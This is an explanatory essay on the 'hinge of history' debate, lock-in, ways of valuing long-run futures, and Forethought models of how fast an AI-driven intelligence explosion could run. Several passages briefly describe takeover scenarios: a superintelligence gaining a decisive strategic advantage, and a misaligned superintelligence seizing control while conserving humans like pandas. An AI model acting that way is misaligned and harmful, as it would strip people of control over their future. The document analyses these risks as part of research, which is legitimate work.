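# Is the intelligence explosion a pivotal period, and which long-run futures should we aim for?

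## What do the two questions mean, and where did they come from?

An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid growth in the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI), during which AI systems do the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Writers now use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that matches people across cognitive work, and superintelligence for AI that far exceeds the best people at it.

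Some philosophers and AI researchers think that the years around an intelligence explosion could settle how the long-run future goes, including whether humanity survives, who holds power, and which values guide how people or machines use the resources of space. The first question is whether the period would be that decisive or whether its effects might fade with time. The second is what people should aim for if they can affect how the period turns out. Should they try to prevent catastrophe and reach a future that is at least acceptable, or should they try for a future nearly as good as any that is possible?

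Which futures we should aim for depends partly on which changes can last. Extinction is permanent, and if nothing else is, because every reform of laws or values wears off within a few centuries, then preventing extinction is the only way to help the far future and there is no choice of aims. But if values, institutions or a distribution of power can become effectively permanent, which writers on the subject call lock-in, then people might improve the far future without changing the odds of survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, names some arrangements that could become locked in once AGI exists, including a world government, the legal rights of digital beings, and the division of resources beyond Earth. The choice of aim also depends on ethics, because a forecast of AI progress can't settle how much better the best futures would be than a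 merely good one.

### The time of perils

The idea that the present is unusually important for the future began with concerns about dangers other than AI. In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) wrote that "our leverage on the future is high just now." He took "now" to mean the few centuries around the reader's own year. He thought this period was special because, for the first time on Earth, a species had become able to wipe itself out and to leave for other worlds. The same technology made both possible. Sagan estimated that someone who landed at a random moment in the planet's history would have less than one chance in ten million of arriving in this period.

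Sagan imagined many civilisations passing through the same "time of perils". Some survive by limiting what they do with their knowledge, and others perish. He proposed keeping the Earth habitable and also founding self-sufficient communities elsewhere, so that one disaster could not reach everybody.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had already argued that people should assume they do not live at a special time. From that assumption alone, he calculated that humanity would last at least another 12 years and at most another 8 million, with 97.5% confidence in each limit. Sagan replied that we know more about our situation than our position in time. One of the two new powers threatens our survival and the other improves our chances, so the short-term outlook is worse than Gott's figures imply, and the long-term outlook is better if we survive the short term. This reply shows that the present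 is unusual, but leaves open whether a later century will be more so.

A decade before Sagan, the philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar claim in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), writing that the next few centuries would be "the most important in human history". In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", the phrase that gave the later debate its name. Parfit thought that if people act wisely for a few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. He therefore answered the practical question this way: "What now matters most is that we avoid ending human history." EA Forum's *Hinge of history*, an encyclopedia entry kept by the effective altruism community, lists Toby Ord, who wrote a book on existential risk, and the philanthropic researcher Holden Karnofsky among those who have since endorsed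 the claim.

Parfit gave little argument for his claim that we live at the hinge of history. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, collected Parfit's remarks and found only assertions in the books and one brief argument in a 2015 talk. Parfit argued there that a large asteroid or some other disaster could end a species confined to one planet, and that the danger will be less critical once people have spread out. He added that more is at stake if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, because then only we can give rise to a civilisation that fills a galaxy and lasts for billions of years.

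A high risk of extinction today can guide what people do only if other things are also true. MacAskill points out that if the risk will be even higher in some later century, that century may matter more than ours. If the risk stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect. And if nobody can reduce the risk, knowing about it doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

### Superintelligence and the control of the future

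A separate line of thought puts the decisive moment at the arrival of superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that superintelligence would be the most important invention ever made, since it would do research itself and so bring explosive progress in every field. One use for such progress might be to settle the part of the universe that people could reach, which Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued could sustain an enormous number of happy lives. Each year of delay forgoes some of those lives, but Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should still put safety before speed, because a catastrophe would forfeit the whole future and a delay only some years of it.

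Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, moved the emphasis from survival to values. They thought AI was unlikely to be malicious, but that even an AI with no ill will could take the energy and matter people need and use them for something else. They compared human intelligence to the first self-replicating molecule, which was crude by later standards but mattered because it came first. They thought the first self-improving AIs might have a similarly large effect on what follows, for similar reasons. On their account, the values of future intelligences will shape future civilisations.

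Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) joined these ideas into one argument, which *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* sets out premise by premise. People will probably build a superintelligence within decades or centuries. Some superintelligent agent will then probably gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning no power on Earth could stop it from doing as it pleased. Such an agent would probably capture most of the "cosmic endowment", Bostrom's name for all the reachable resources in the universe. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one of the book's chapters, gives Bostrom's estimate that this endowment could provide enough computation to run at least 10<sup>58</sup> human lives as brain emulations.

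In the version that MacAskill attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, an AI improves itself until it surpasses all of humanity combined, perhaps within days or weeks. How resources are used then depends on the AI's goals or, if people control it, on their preferences. MacAskill treats this as an example of the broader "Value Lock-In" view, which holds that a coming technology will let those alive at the time preserve their values indefinitely and so steer civilisation permanently. The broader view doesn't require a single dominant AI or an explosion within weeks, so objections to those details don't refute it.

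The two pictures also imply different goals. Survival is the obvious goal if the danger is that human history ends, but humanity could survive and still lose nearly everything worth having if the wrong values prevail.

### Expected value, and the difference between pivotal and influential

Both pictures draw on longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future matter greatly to what we should do now. Strong longtermism is the view that these effects matter most. Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) distinguishes two forms of this view, one about which options have the best results and one about what people ought to do. Someone can accept the first and still believe that promises, rights or duties to the living sometimes forbid the option with the best results.

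Nobody knows the results in advance, so longtermists usually compare options by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Suppose a philanthropist can do 1 unit of good today for certain, or pass the money to someone who has a 50% chance of finding a use worth 2 units and a 50% chance of finding one worth 0.5. Passing it on has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so it is the better choice. If the chance of finding the better use drops to 10%, the expected value is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the philanthropist should spend the money now.

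That example comes from MacAskill's attempt to make the phrase "most important time" precise. MacAskill's measure, influentialness, is how much expected good a unit of resources does if someone spends it directly at a given time instead of investing it. Much of the debate needs the distinction between influential times and pivotal times, when what happens largely determines what comes after. Imagine a hunter-gatherer who is in a position to shape the whole future of the human race but has no way of knowing it. That person lives at a pivotal time but not an influential one, because they cannot tell which action would change history and so cannot turn resources into expected good.

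Influence therefore depends on knowledge as much as on opportunity. If people today have a 60% chance of choosing the right use for their resources, and their successors will have an 80% chance with the same options, then the present is the less influential time, and it would be worth giving up as much as a fifth of the possible value to let the successors choose. People can be influential in this sense without changing history. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do, and could have talked him out of politics but didn't, had great influence. Influence also varies among people alive at the same time. A farmer in the Central African Republic may have no access to opportunities that a government official has.

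So an intelligence explosion could be pivotal and still leave almost everyone in the hunter-gatherer's position. Demanding proof that the period is pivotal before acting would be the opposite mistake, because influentialness is a matter of expected value. A modest probability may be enough to justify acting if people can tell which actions would help. MacAskill concluded in 2020 that the present is probably not the most influential time in history.

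### Putting a number on a whole future

To answer the practical question, people need to compare an acceptable future with a near-best one, which requires knowing what it means for one future to be twice as good as another. Nobody can observe the value of a future directly. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays (two co-written with Fin Moorhouse), MacAskill (2025) therefore measures it using gambles, a standard method in decision theory.

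The scale has two fixed points. Extinction, meaning that no humans remain and nothing of moral value has taken their place, has value 0. A best feasible future has value 1. "Feasible" keeps this within reason: it is a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, roughly the best in ten thousand, and not the best that anyone could imagine. Now take any other future, *F*, and look for the probability *p* at which the following two prospects are equally good:

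- *F*, for certain;
- a gamble with probability *p* of a best feasible future and probability 1 − *p* of extinction.

That probability is the value of *F*. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction, which makes the best feasible future twice as good as that one. A future is worth 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Futures worse than extinction have negative values. A terrible future is worth −1 if a coin flip between it and the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction.

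These numbers are shares of what was achievable, so a future at 0.1 might still be wonderful for everyone who lives in it. But anyone who gives a peaceful and abundant world 0.1 has to accept that a gamble with an 89% chance of extinction and an 11% chance of the best feasible future is better than getting that world for certain. Most people would strongly resist that conclusion, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that low scores for such futures are not intuitively obvious. They add that calling a gamble better doesn't mean that anyone may take it, since it might be very wrong to impose such a risk on other people.

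The method works only for moral views that can rank all prospects consistently. Some reasonable views can't, such as those on which certain futures are incomparable, and the essays mostly set these aside. Each moral view also has its own scale. A small, happy civilisation that never left the solar system might score close to 1 on a view that gives little weight to population size, but close to 0 on one that adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives.

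| Kind of future | Value on the scale |
|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 |
| Near-best (some authors say "eutopia") | at least 0.9 |
| Mostly-great | at least 0.5 |
| Acceptable | no fixed number; avoids existential catastrophe |
| Extinction | 0 |

The thresholds are just for convenience. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, though only the second makes a future mostly-great.

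An acceptable future, which Bostrom calls an "OK outcome", is any future that avoids existential catastrophe, so its definition includes no number. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of the future's potential value. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example of such a catastrophe in which humans survive. A misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with ours) takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as we have conserved giant pandas.

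It is less clear how much must be lost before an outcome counts as a catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several definitions, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value. The choice of definition matters for a future that suffers no disaster but settles at 0.1. Such a future misses nine-tenths of what was possible, which sounds like the destruction of most potential value, but MacAskill counts it as one in which we survived and reserves "existential catastrophe" for a near-total loss. On that usage, acceptable futures range from just above 0 to 1.

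MacAskill splits the prospects for the long run into two factors. Surviving is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we do. If Surviving is 0.8, Flourishing is 0.1, and catastrophe counts as zero, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. People who aim for an acceptable future are trying to raise Surviving, as Bostrom's rule of thumb "Maxipok" recommends, and people who aim for a near-best one are trying to raise Flourishing.

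## Do we live at the most influential time in history?

MacAskill's doubts about the hinge of history bear on whether people who want to improve the long-run future should spend their money now or invest it for someone to spend later. He begins with the case for waiting. If civilisation could last for billions of years, a delay of two centuries gives up almost none of that future. Over that time, money that earns a real return of 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold (1.05<sup>200</sup> ≈ 17,000). If that return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the fund's share of the economy also grows about sevenfold.

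The case for spending now must be that today's opportunities are unusually good, which is what influentialness measures. MacAskill takes the idea from a model by the economist Philip Trammell. In that model, the good a donor can expect to do depends on how much they spend, how quickly returns diminish, and influentialness, a scale factor for the quality of the opportunities at the time.

MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the most influential people ever (the top million, say) out of an astronomical number who will ever live. This is stronger than Parfit's claim about "the next few centuries". He chose the stronger claim because donors today should save their money if the decisive time is still a century away. He published the final version of his argument in 2022, in a book on Parfit's legacy.

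### A very low starting probability

MacAskill's main argument is about the prior, the probability we should give a claim before looking at the particular evidence for it. He uses the self-sampling assumption, which is that we should reason as if we were chosen at random from everyone who will ever exist. On that assumption, a person in Scotland should start with a probability of 100 in 5.4 million of being among the 100 funniest people there.

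If humanity settled just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each as on Earth, there would be about a trillion trillion people to come. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would still be one in 100 million.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 1 in 100 million chance that we live at the most influential time in history, and asks how strong the evidence must be to raise that to 1 in 10. The Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence as how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this factor gives the odds after.

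- Odds before: 1 to about 100 million.
- Odds needed: 1 to 9, which is a probability of 1 in 10.
- Bayes factor needed: 100 million ÷ 9, or about 11 million.

MacAskill rounds this to 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.05) has a Bayes factor of around 3, and by a common convention, 100 counts as decisive. Factors from independent evidence multiply, so it would take about fifteen such trials, all pointing the same way, to reach 11 million. The evidence that we live at the hinge of history consists of informal arguments about things that haven't happened yet, and MacAskill doesn't see how these could be stronger evidence than one good trial.

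A low prior doesn't by itself rule out the hinge claim. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, but we believe our eyes when someone deals it. If the cards come out in perfect order, though, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is "fishy" in the same way, because bad reasoning is an obvious rival explanation for why we believe it. Events around us are easier to notice than events in other centuries, and people who want more action against extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger. He cites Li Si, who called his own time "the one moment in ten thousand ages" when he urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states.

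MacAskill's 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, an early version of the paper, quantified this suspicion. If people in even one of the past hundred centuries would have had equally convincing signs that theirs was the crucial time, such signs have a Bayes factor of at most 100. A factor of 100 would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill's overall estimate at the time was between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt "very made-up".

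### Influence that grows with knowledge

MacAskill's second argument is an induction from history, meant to work whatever prior one starts with. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They didn't know about most of the natural threats to human survival and could have done nothing about them. They thought slavery and torture were acceptable. We would surely prefer that they had passed their money on to us instead of spending it on their best idea for the distant future.

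The same holds to a lesser degree for 1920 and 1970. Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and the ethics of population size became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. So influence has grown, mostly because knowledge has, and there is more to learn. For example, we still have no good theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value, and little idea of how well civilisation would recover from a great disaster. MacAskill concludes that people in later centuries will probably be able to do more good with the same resources than we can.

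### What is unusual about the present

MacAskill accepts that some features of our time should raise the probability that it is the most influential a good deal. One is that everyone lives on a single planet. This leaves us all exposed to a single disaster, as Parfit noted. It also makes any one person's resources an unusually large share of the total and lets anyone communicate with almost anyone else instantly. None of this would be true of people in a civilisation spread over many stars.

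He gives several reasons why it isn't enough. The chance of a large asteroid strike is only about one in a hundred million per year, and people would probably survive one. Ord put the total existential risk this century at about one in six and attributed almost two-thirds of it to misaligned AI, which could follow people to other planets. The single-planet period may also last thousands or tens of thousands of years, in which case our century isn't unusual within it. Even a civilisation that filled the solar system would stay closely connected, since light crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour.

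The other feature is rapid growth, which MacAskill considers the strongest argument against his view. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Even at 2% a year, in 10,000 years it would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth near this rate must be temporary. A period of rapid growth is also when people are most likely to invent whatever technology decides the future. But MacAskill points out that this argument applies to the next few thousand years, not the present century in particular. He adds that fast change makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which reduces the influence of the people who make them.

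### Does the low prior hold up?

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill is addressing a different claim from Parfit's. For Parfit, the hinge is a time when human survival is in doubt. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives in vast numbers. If we knew his version was true, we would know that humanity wasn't going to go extinct this century, so preventing extinction wouldn't be urgent.

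The natural fix is to require only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, and Mogensen shows that the prior then rises enormously. Let *N* be the relevant population in millions. If we knew *N*, the chance of being in the top million would be 1/*N*. When *N* is uncertain, the right prior is the average of 1/*N* over the possibilities, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of *N*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, to the prior, which is about thirteen orders of magnitude more than one in a million trillion.

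William Kiely had made a similar point about centuries in a comment on the 2019 post. Assuming a 1% risk of extinction in each century, he calculated a prior of about 4.65% that the present century is the most influential of those remaining. MacAskill admitted that he had averaged wrongly, but replied that longtermists should care about the cases where the future is large, and that in those cases the chance that this century is the most influential is still tiny. Kiely answered that a future may turn out small because people failed to avert an avoidable danger.

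Kiely's answer is a good one, because MacAskill's assumption of a long future excludes the case where humanity dies out in a preventable catastrophe, and the people alive at that time would have had an extraordinary opportunity to do good. But the corrected prior doesn't show that we live at the most influential time. Part of the added probability comes from futures that are short whatever anyone does, and being the most influential person in one of those means little.

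Ord attacks the uniform prior more directly in his comments on the post. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, and either would prevent anything decisive from happening later. So the probability that a given century is the decisive one should fall as we look further ahead. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if an event hasn't happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,002 for the next century. But because population has grown, about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. If we measure history in lives instead of years, the chance rises to about 5%, or 2.5% with a slightly different rule.

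MacAskill raised several problems with this rule. Its answer depends on whether the count starts with the first humans, the first farms or the first factories. It also implies that the first person who ever lived should have been 50% confident of being the strongest person ever. Ord replied that the rule suits only events that make later ones impossible, or cases where the size of the future population is radically uncertain. He conceded that the rule has a further problem, because it gives only about a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a decisive event.

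The 5% figure is therefore weak, but Ord's more general point still holds. MacAskill agreed in the comments that earlier generations deserve more weight, though he thought a prior that falls as fast as Ord's was too extreme. Ord also pointed out that the uniform prior supports conclusions it shouldn't. If humanity went extinct this century, it would not be surprising if this century, or one close to it, had been the most influential. So anyone who is almost certain that we don't live at the most influential time must also be almost certain that no extinction or permanent lock-in is near. An assumption about random sampling is weak support for such a confident forecast about weapons, pandemics and AI.

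Others argued that living earlier gives people more influence. In his reply, *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, Buck Shlegeris credits some of the main arguments to three people, including Carl Shulman. Shulman argued that if a later era is about as likely as ours to contain a decisive event but has billions of times as many people, each person in that era can expect to have far less effect on the event. He suggested that 1960 may have been an even better time than now for one more altruist to work on existential risk, because almost nobody else was doing so. This argument gives a reason to expect influence to fall over time, which the uniform prior leaves out. It also implies that our own time may already be past the peak.

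Karnofsky reached a stronger conclusion in *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 series of blog posts. He argued that AI able to automate scientific and technological research could well arrive this century and lead to a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. He considered the objection that this would make our time suspiciously special, and replied that our time is special on any view in which humanity has a long future among the stars, since we would then be among the earliest people who ever live. This answers the charge that nobody should believe they occupy an unusual position, but a sceptic can respond that our seeming so early is itself a reason to doubt that a vast future lies ahead. Karnofsky's claim is also mainly that the century is pivotal, which doesn't settle whether a donor should spend now. The claim depends on how fast AI will progress and whether its effects will last.

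The argument from a low prior is much weaker when we ask only what a donor needs to know. Nobody can send money to people a million years from now, so MacAskill grants that we should compare ourselves only with people we can pass resources to, perhaps over the next thousand years. Ben Snodin's *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* gives the example of a single 20-year period in the next 1,000 years when it would be best to spend. The prior probability that we are in that period is 1 in 50. Raising it to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 5.4, compared with 11 million for the original claim, so ordinary evidence could be enough.

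### Does the trend favour waiting?

Mogensen finds the inductive argument unclear at several points. MacAskill measures expected good using our probabilities, not those of past people. But ignorance in 1600 didn't reduce the good a person could have done, only their chance of finding the right action. To repair the argument, Mogensen suggests asking how much good past people would have done if they had tried to do the most good, using their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen and ours to judge the results.

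He finds the distinction between spending and investing harder to fix. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count lasting changes in a society's values as direct spending. It isn't clear why these should be classed differently. Defining investment as giving up a benefit now for one in the distant future would make everything a longtermist does investment, leaving no choice between spending and investing.

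Even if we settle the definitions, the trend doesn't support waiting. A donor has to compare the good that a pound does when spent today with the good it does when invested today. MacAskill shows only that direct spending has become more effective over time. Suppose that investing has always done exactly as much good as spending, so both have become more effective at the same rate. Spending would show the same upward trend, but donors would have no reason to prefer investing. This is Mogensen's most damaging objection, because he grants that knowledge and influence have both grown and denies that this is a reason to wait.

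Commenters on the 2019 post also doubted that a fund could keep its founders' values for a century, and one cited figures suggesting that 11% to 18% of committed people drift away from their values each year. MacAskill thought a carefully designed fund could keep its expected annual losses below a 2% real return. He also favoured a mixed strategy, with some people working on near-term risks and others preparing for a later hinge. Shulman noted that the effective altruism movement was already investing most of its resources, because large donors were holding back most of their money and much of the spending went on building new fields.

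### When is reducing risk worth so much?

Suppose that extinction risk really is unusually high today. It may seem obvious that reducing it is then enormously valuable, but the philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, shows that this doesn't follow. He starts from a simple model of Ord's. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value comes afterwards. The expected value of the future is then

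*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 4*v*. With a risk of 0.1%, it is 999*v*.

Suppose we remove this century's risk entirely but can't change the risk in later centuries. Humanity is certain to get this century's *v*, and then faces the same prospects as before, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The gain is therefore *v*, the value of one century, whatever the level of risk. At 20% risk, the value of the future rises from 4*v* to 5*v*, and at 0.1% it rises from 999*v* to 1,000*v*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century.

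More optimistic assumptions don't change this much if the risk stays at 20%. Thorstad lets each century's value grow with the square of its number, so the tenth century is worth 100 times the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5*v*. If every century instead has the same value but we could cut the risk by a tenth in all of them, the gain would be only five-ninths of *v*.

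The huge values that longtermists hope for appear only if risk is high now and then falls sharply. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, counting this one, and a much lower *r*<sub>low</sub> ever after. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* then gains

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *f* × *r*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> × *v*(1 − *r*<sub>low</sub>)/*r*<sub>low</sub>.

The first term is at most *v*. Nearly all the value comes from the second term, which reflects the higher chance of reaching the safe period. The second term grows as the later risk falls and shrinks rapidly as the dangerous period gets longer. The table gives Thorstad's results for a one-tenth cut in this century's risk, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period.

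| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long life will follow, it makes sense to spend a great deal on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the remaining time.

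So those who think that reducing risk has astronomical value need a reason to expect that the danger will soon pass. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would reduce risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. The economic researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies would spend more on safety and less on consumption. Thorstad answers that the worst risks come more from new technology than from consumption, and that safety research can create new dangers. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth.

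He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every other risk. This possibility matters most for anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion is near, because their argument depends on AI both making the present dangerous and bringing about safety that lasts for a very long time.

### What MacAskill has said since

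In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, interviewed MacAskill about his earlier scepticism. He said that he had "really changed" his view on AI timelines and took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had also changed his mind about method. His sceptical case had relied on the "outside view", the assumption that broad trends will continue and that any one time is unlikely to be special. After an informal comparison of track records, he thought that people who reason from the details of how a system works had done better on the COVID-19 pandemic, solar power and AI. He acknowledged, though, that expert forecasters don't share many of his current views.

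In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill said that the next five or ten years "really are a special time", because AI is going from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, and that can happen only once. He didn't say that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, or withdraw his argument for investing. His answer didn't go quite as far as the heading 80,000 Hours gave this part of the interview, "Will was wrong(ish)".

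## How fast could AI-driven progress become?

MacAskill's newer view depends on how much AI could speed up the rest of science and technology. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They define a century of progress as everything people would invent and discover by 2125 at the pace of the last hundred years.

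"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates this pace with a thought experiment that compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the negotiators had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course.

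If everything sped up equally, including human thought, the same events would happen sooner. But people can't think or hold elections ten times faster, so MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second comparison, in which technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### From research to technology and industry

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort, measured by how many human researchers it would take to do the same work, grows much faster. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these trends could support 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before, a growth rate of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

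AI research effort starts from a small base, so at first this growth makes little difference to the total. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total rises sharply. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a conservative case in which training runs have stopped getting bigger by that point and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the following decade.

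Increasing research effort ten-million-fold would bring less than ten million times the progress, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first and people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects in a standard model of economic growth, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative case, the decade would bring more than three centuries of progress.

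Research also needs laboratories, machines and clinical trials, which extra thinking can't replace. To allow for this, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, and their conservative case still exceeds that a thousandfold. The size of this allowance is a guess. They also note that overall progress is an average, so very fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could offset a lack of any in medicine. That makes the headline claim easier to meet but less informative, because a century's worth of progress in mathematics wouldn't necessarily bring new weapons or longer lives.

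A separate industrial stage could follow. At present, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If AI and robots could do almost all skilled physical work, factories could build more factories without that limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could then double every few years or even every few months, judging by how fast manufacturers now build factories and robots. There is plenty of energy for this, since the energy people produce is only about 0.01% of what reaches the Earth as sunlight. But the industrial stage needs cheap and dextrous robots, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. People would have to help build the first good ones, so this stage would start more slowly.

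### The software feedback loop

The conservative case doesn't depend on AI improving itself. If AI also takes over the research that improves AI, each advance could speed up the next, as Good imagined. New chips take a long time to design and manufacture, so the fastest feedback loop would improve only software, through better training methods and data, while using existing chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this possibility in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

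Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Eth and Davidson express the balance between these effects as *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same chips can do twice as much cognitive work.

If *r* is 0.7, each doubling of software takes 2<sup>1/0.7</sup> ≈ 2.7 times as much research as the one before. The last doubling also doubled the AI workforce, so the next takes 2.7 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.35 times as long. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes only 2<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 1.26 times as much research, and so 0.63 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if below.

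Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months, and guess that full automation of AI research might cut this to a month or two. The table starts from one month.

| Doubling of software | Time taken if *r* = 0.7 | Time taken if *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 7.6 days |
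| Fifth | 100 days | 4.8 days |

With *r* at 3, the first five doublings take about 74 days. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 82 days, but physical limits would stop it first. With *r* at 0.7, progress gradually slows, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson think this may be close to the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems from all sources, including more and better chips. This improvement would also come when AI could already do all the research.

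The best evidence on *r* comes from image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI estimated it at 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Epoch measured research effort in image recognition by counting the people who published papers in the field, which doesn't reflect how good the researchers were or how many computers they had. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models of this kind.

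MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that the loop would accelerate. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up to his paper with Eth, Davidson estimates about a 60% chance that the loop would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These are years of AI progress at recent rates, so they can't be compared directly with the century of general technological progress in the earlier argument.

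### Ord on the time round the loop

In the *r* = 3 case, the curve has a vertical asymptote at day 82, so it passes every finite level before that day. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that such growth is harder to achieve than models like this imply, because they treat improvement as continuous. In practice, someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

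If the generation time never falls below a week, the loop can run only a finite number of times by any given date. Each run adds a finite amount, so there can be no asymptote, even if the system squares its capability every week, which is faster than any exponential growth. If instead the first run takes a week and each later run takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many runs fit into two weeks (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). Capability then passes every finite level within those two weeks, even if each run adds only one unit.

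Ord proves that there is an asymptote only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound. For the total to be finite, the generation time must approach zero quickly enough. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on approach zero, but their total has no limit, so they produce no asymptote.

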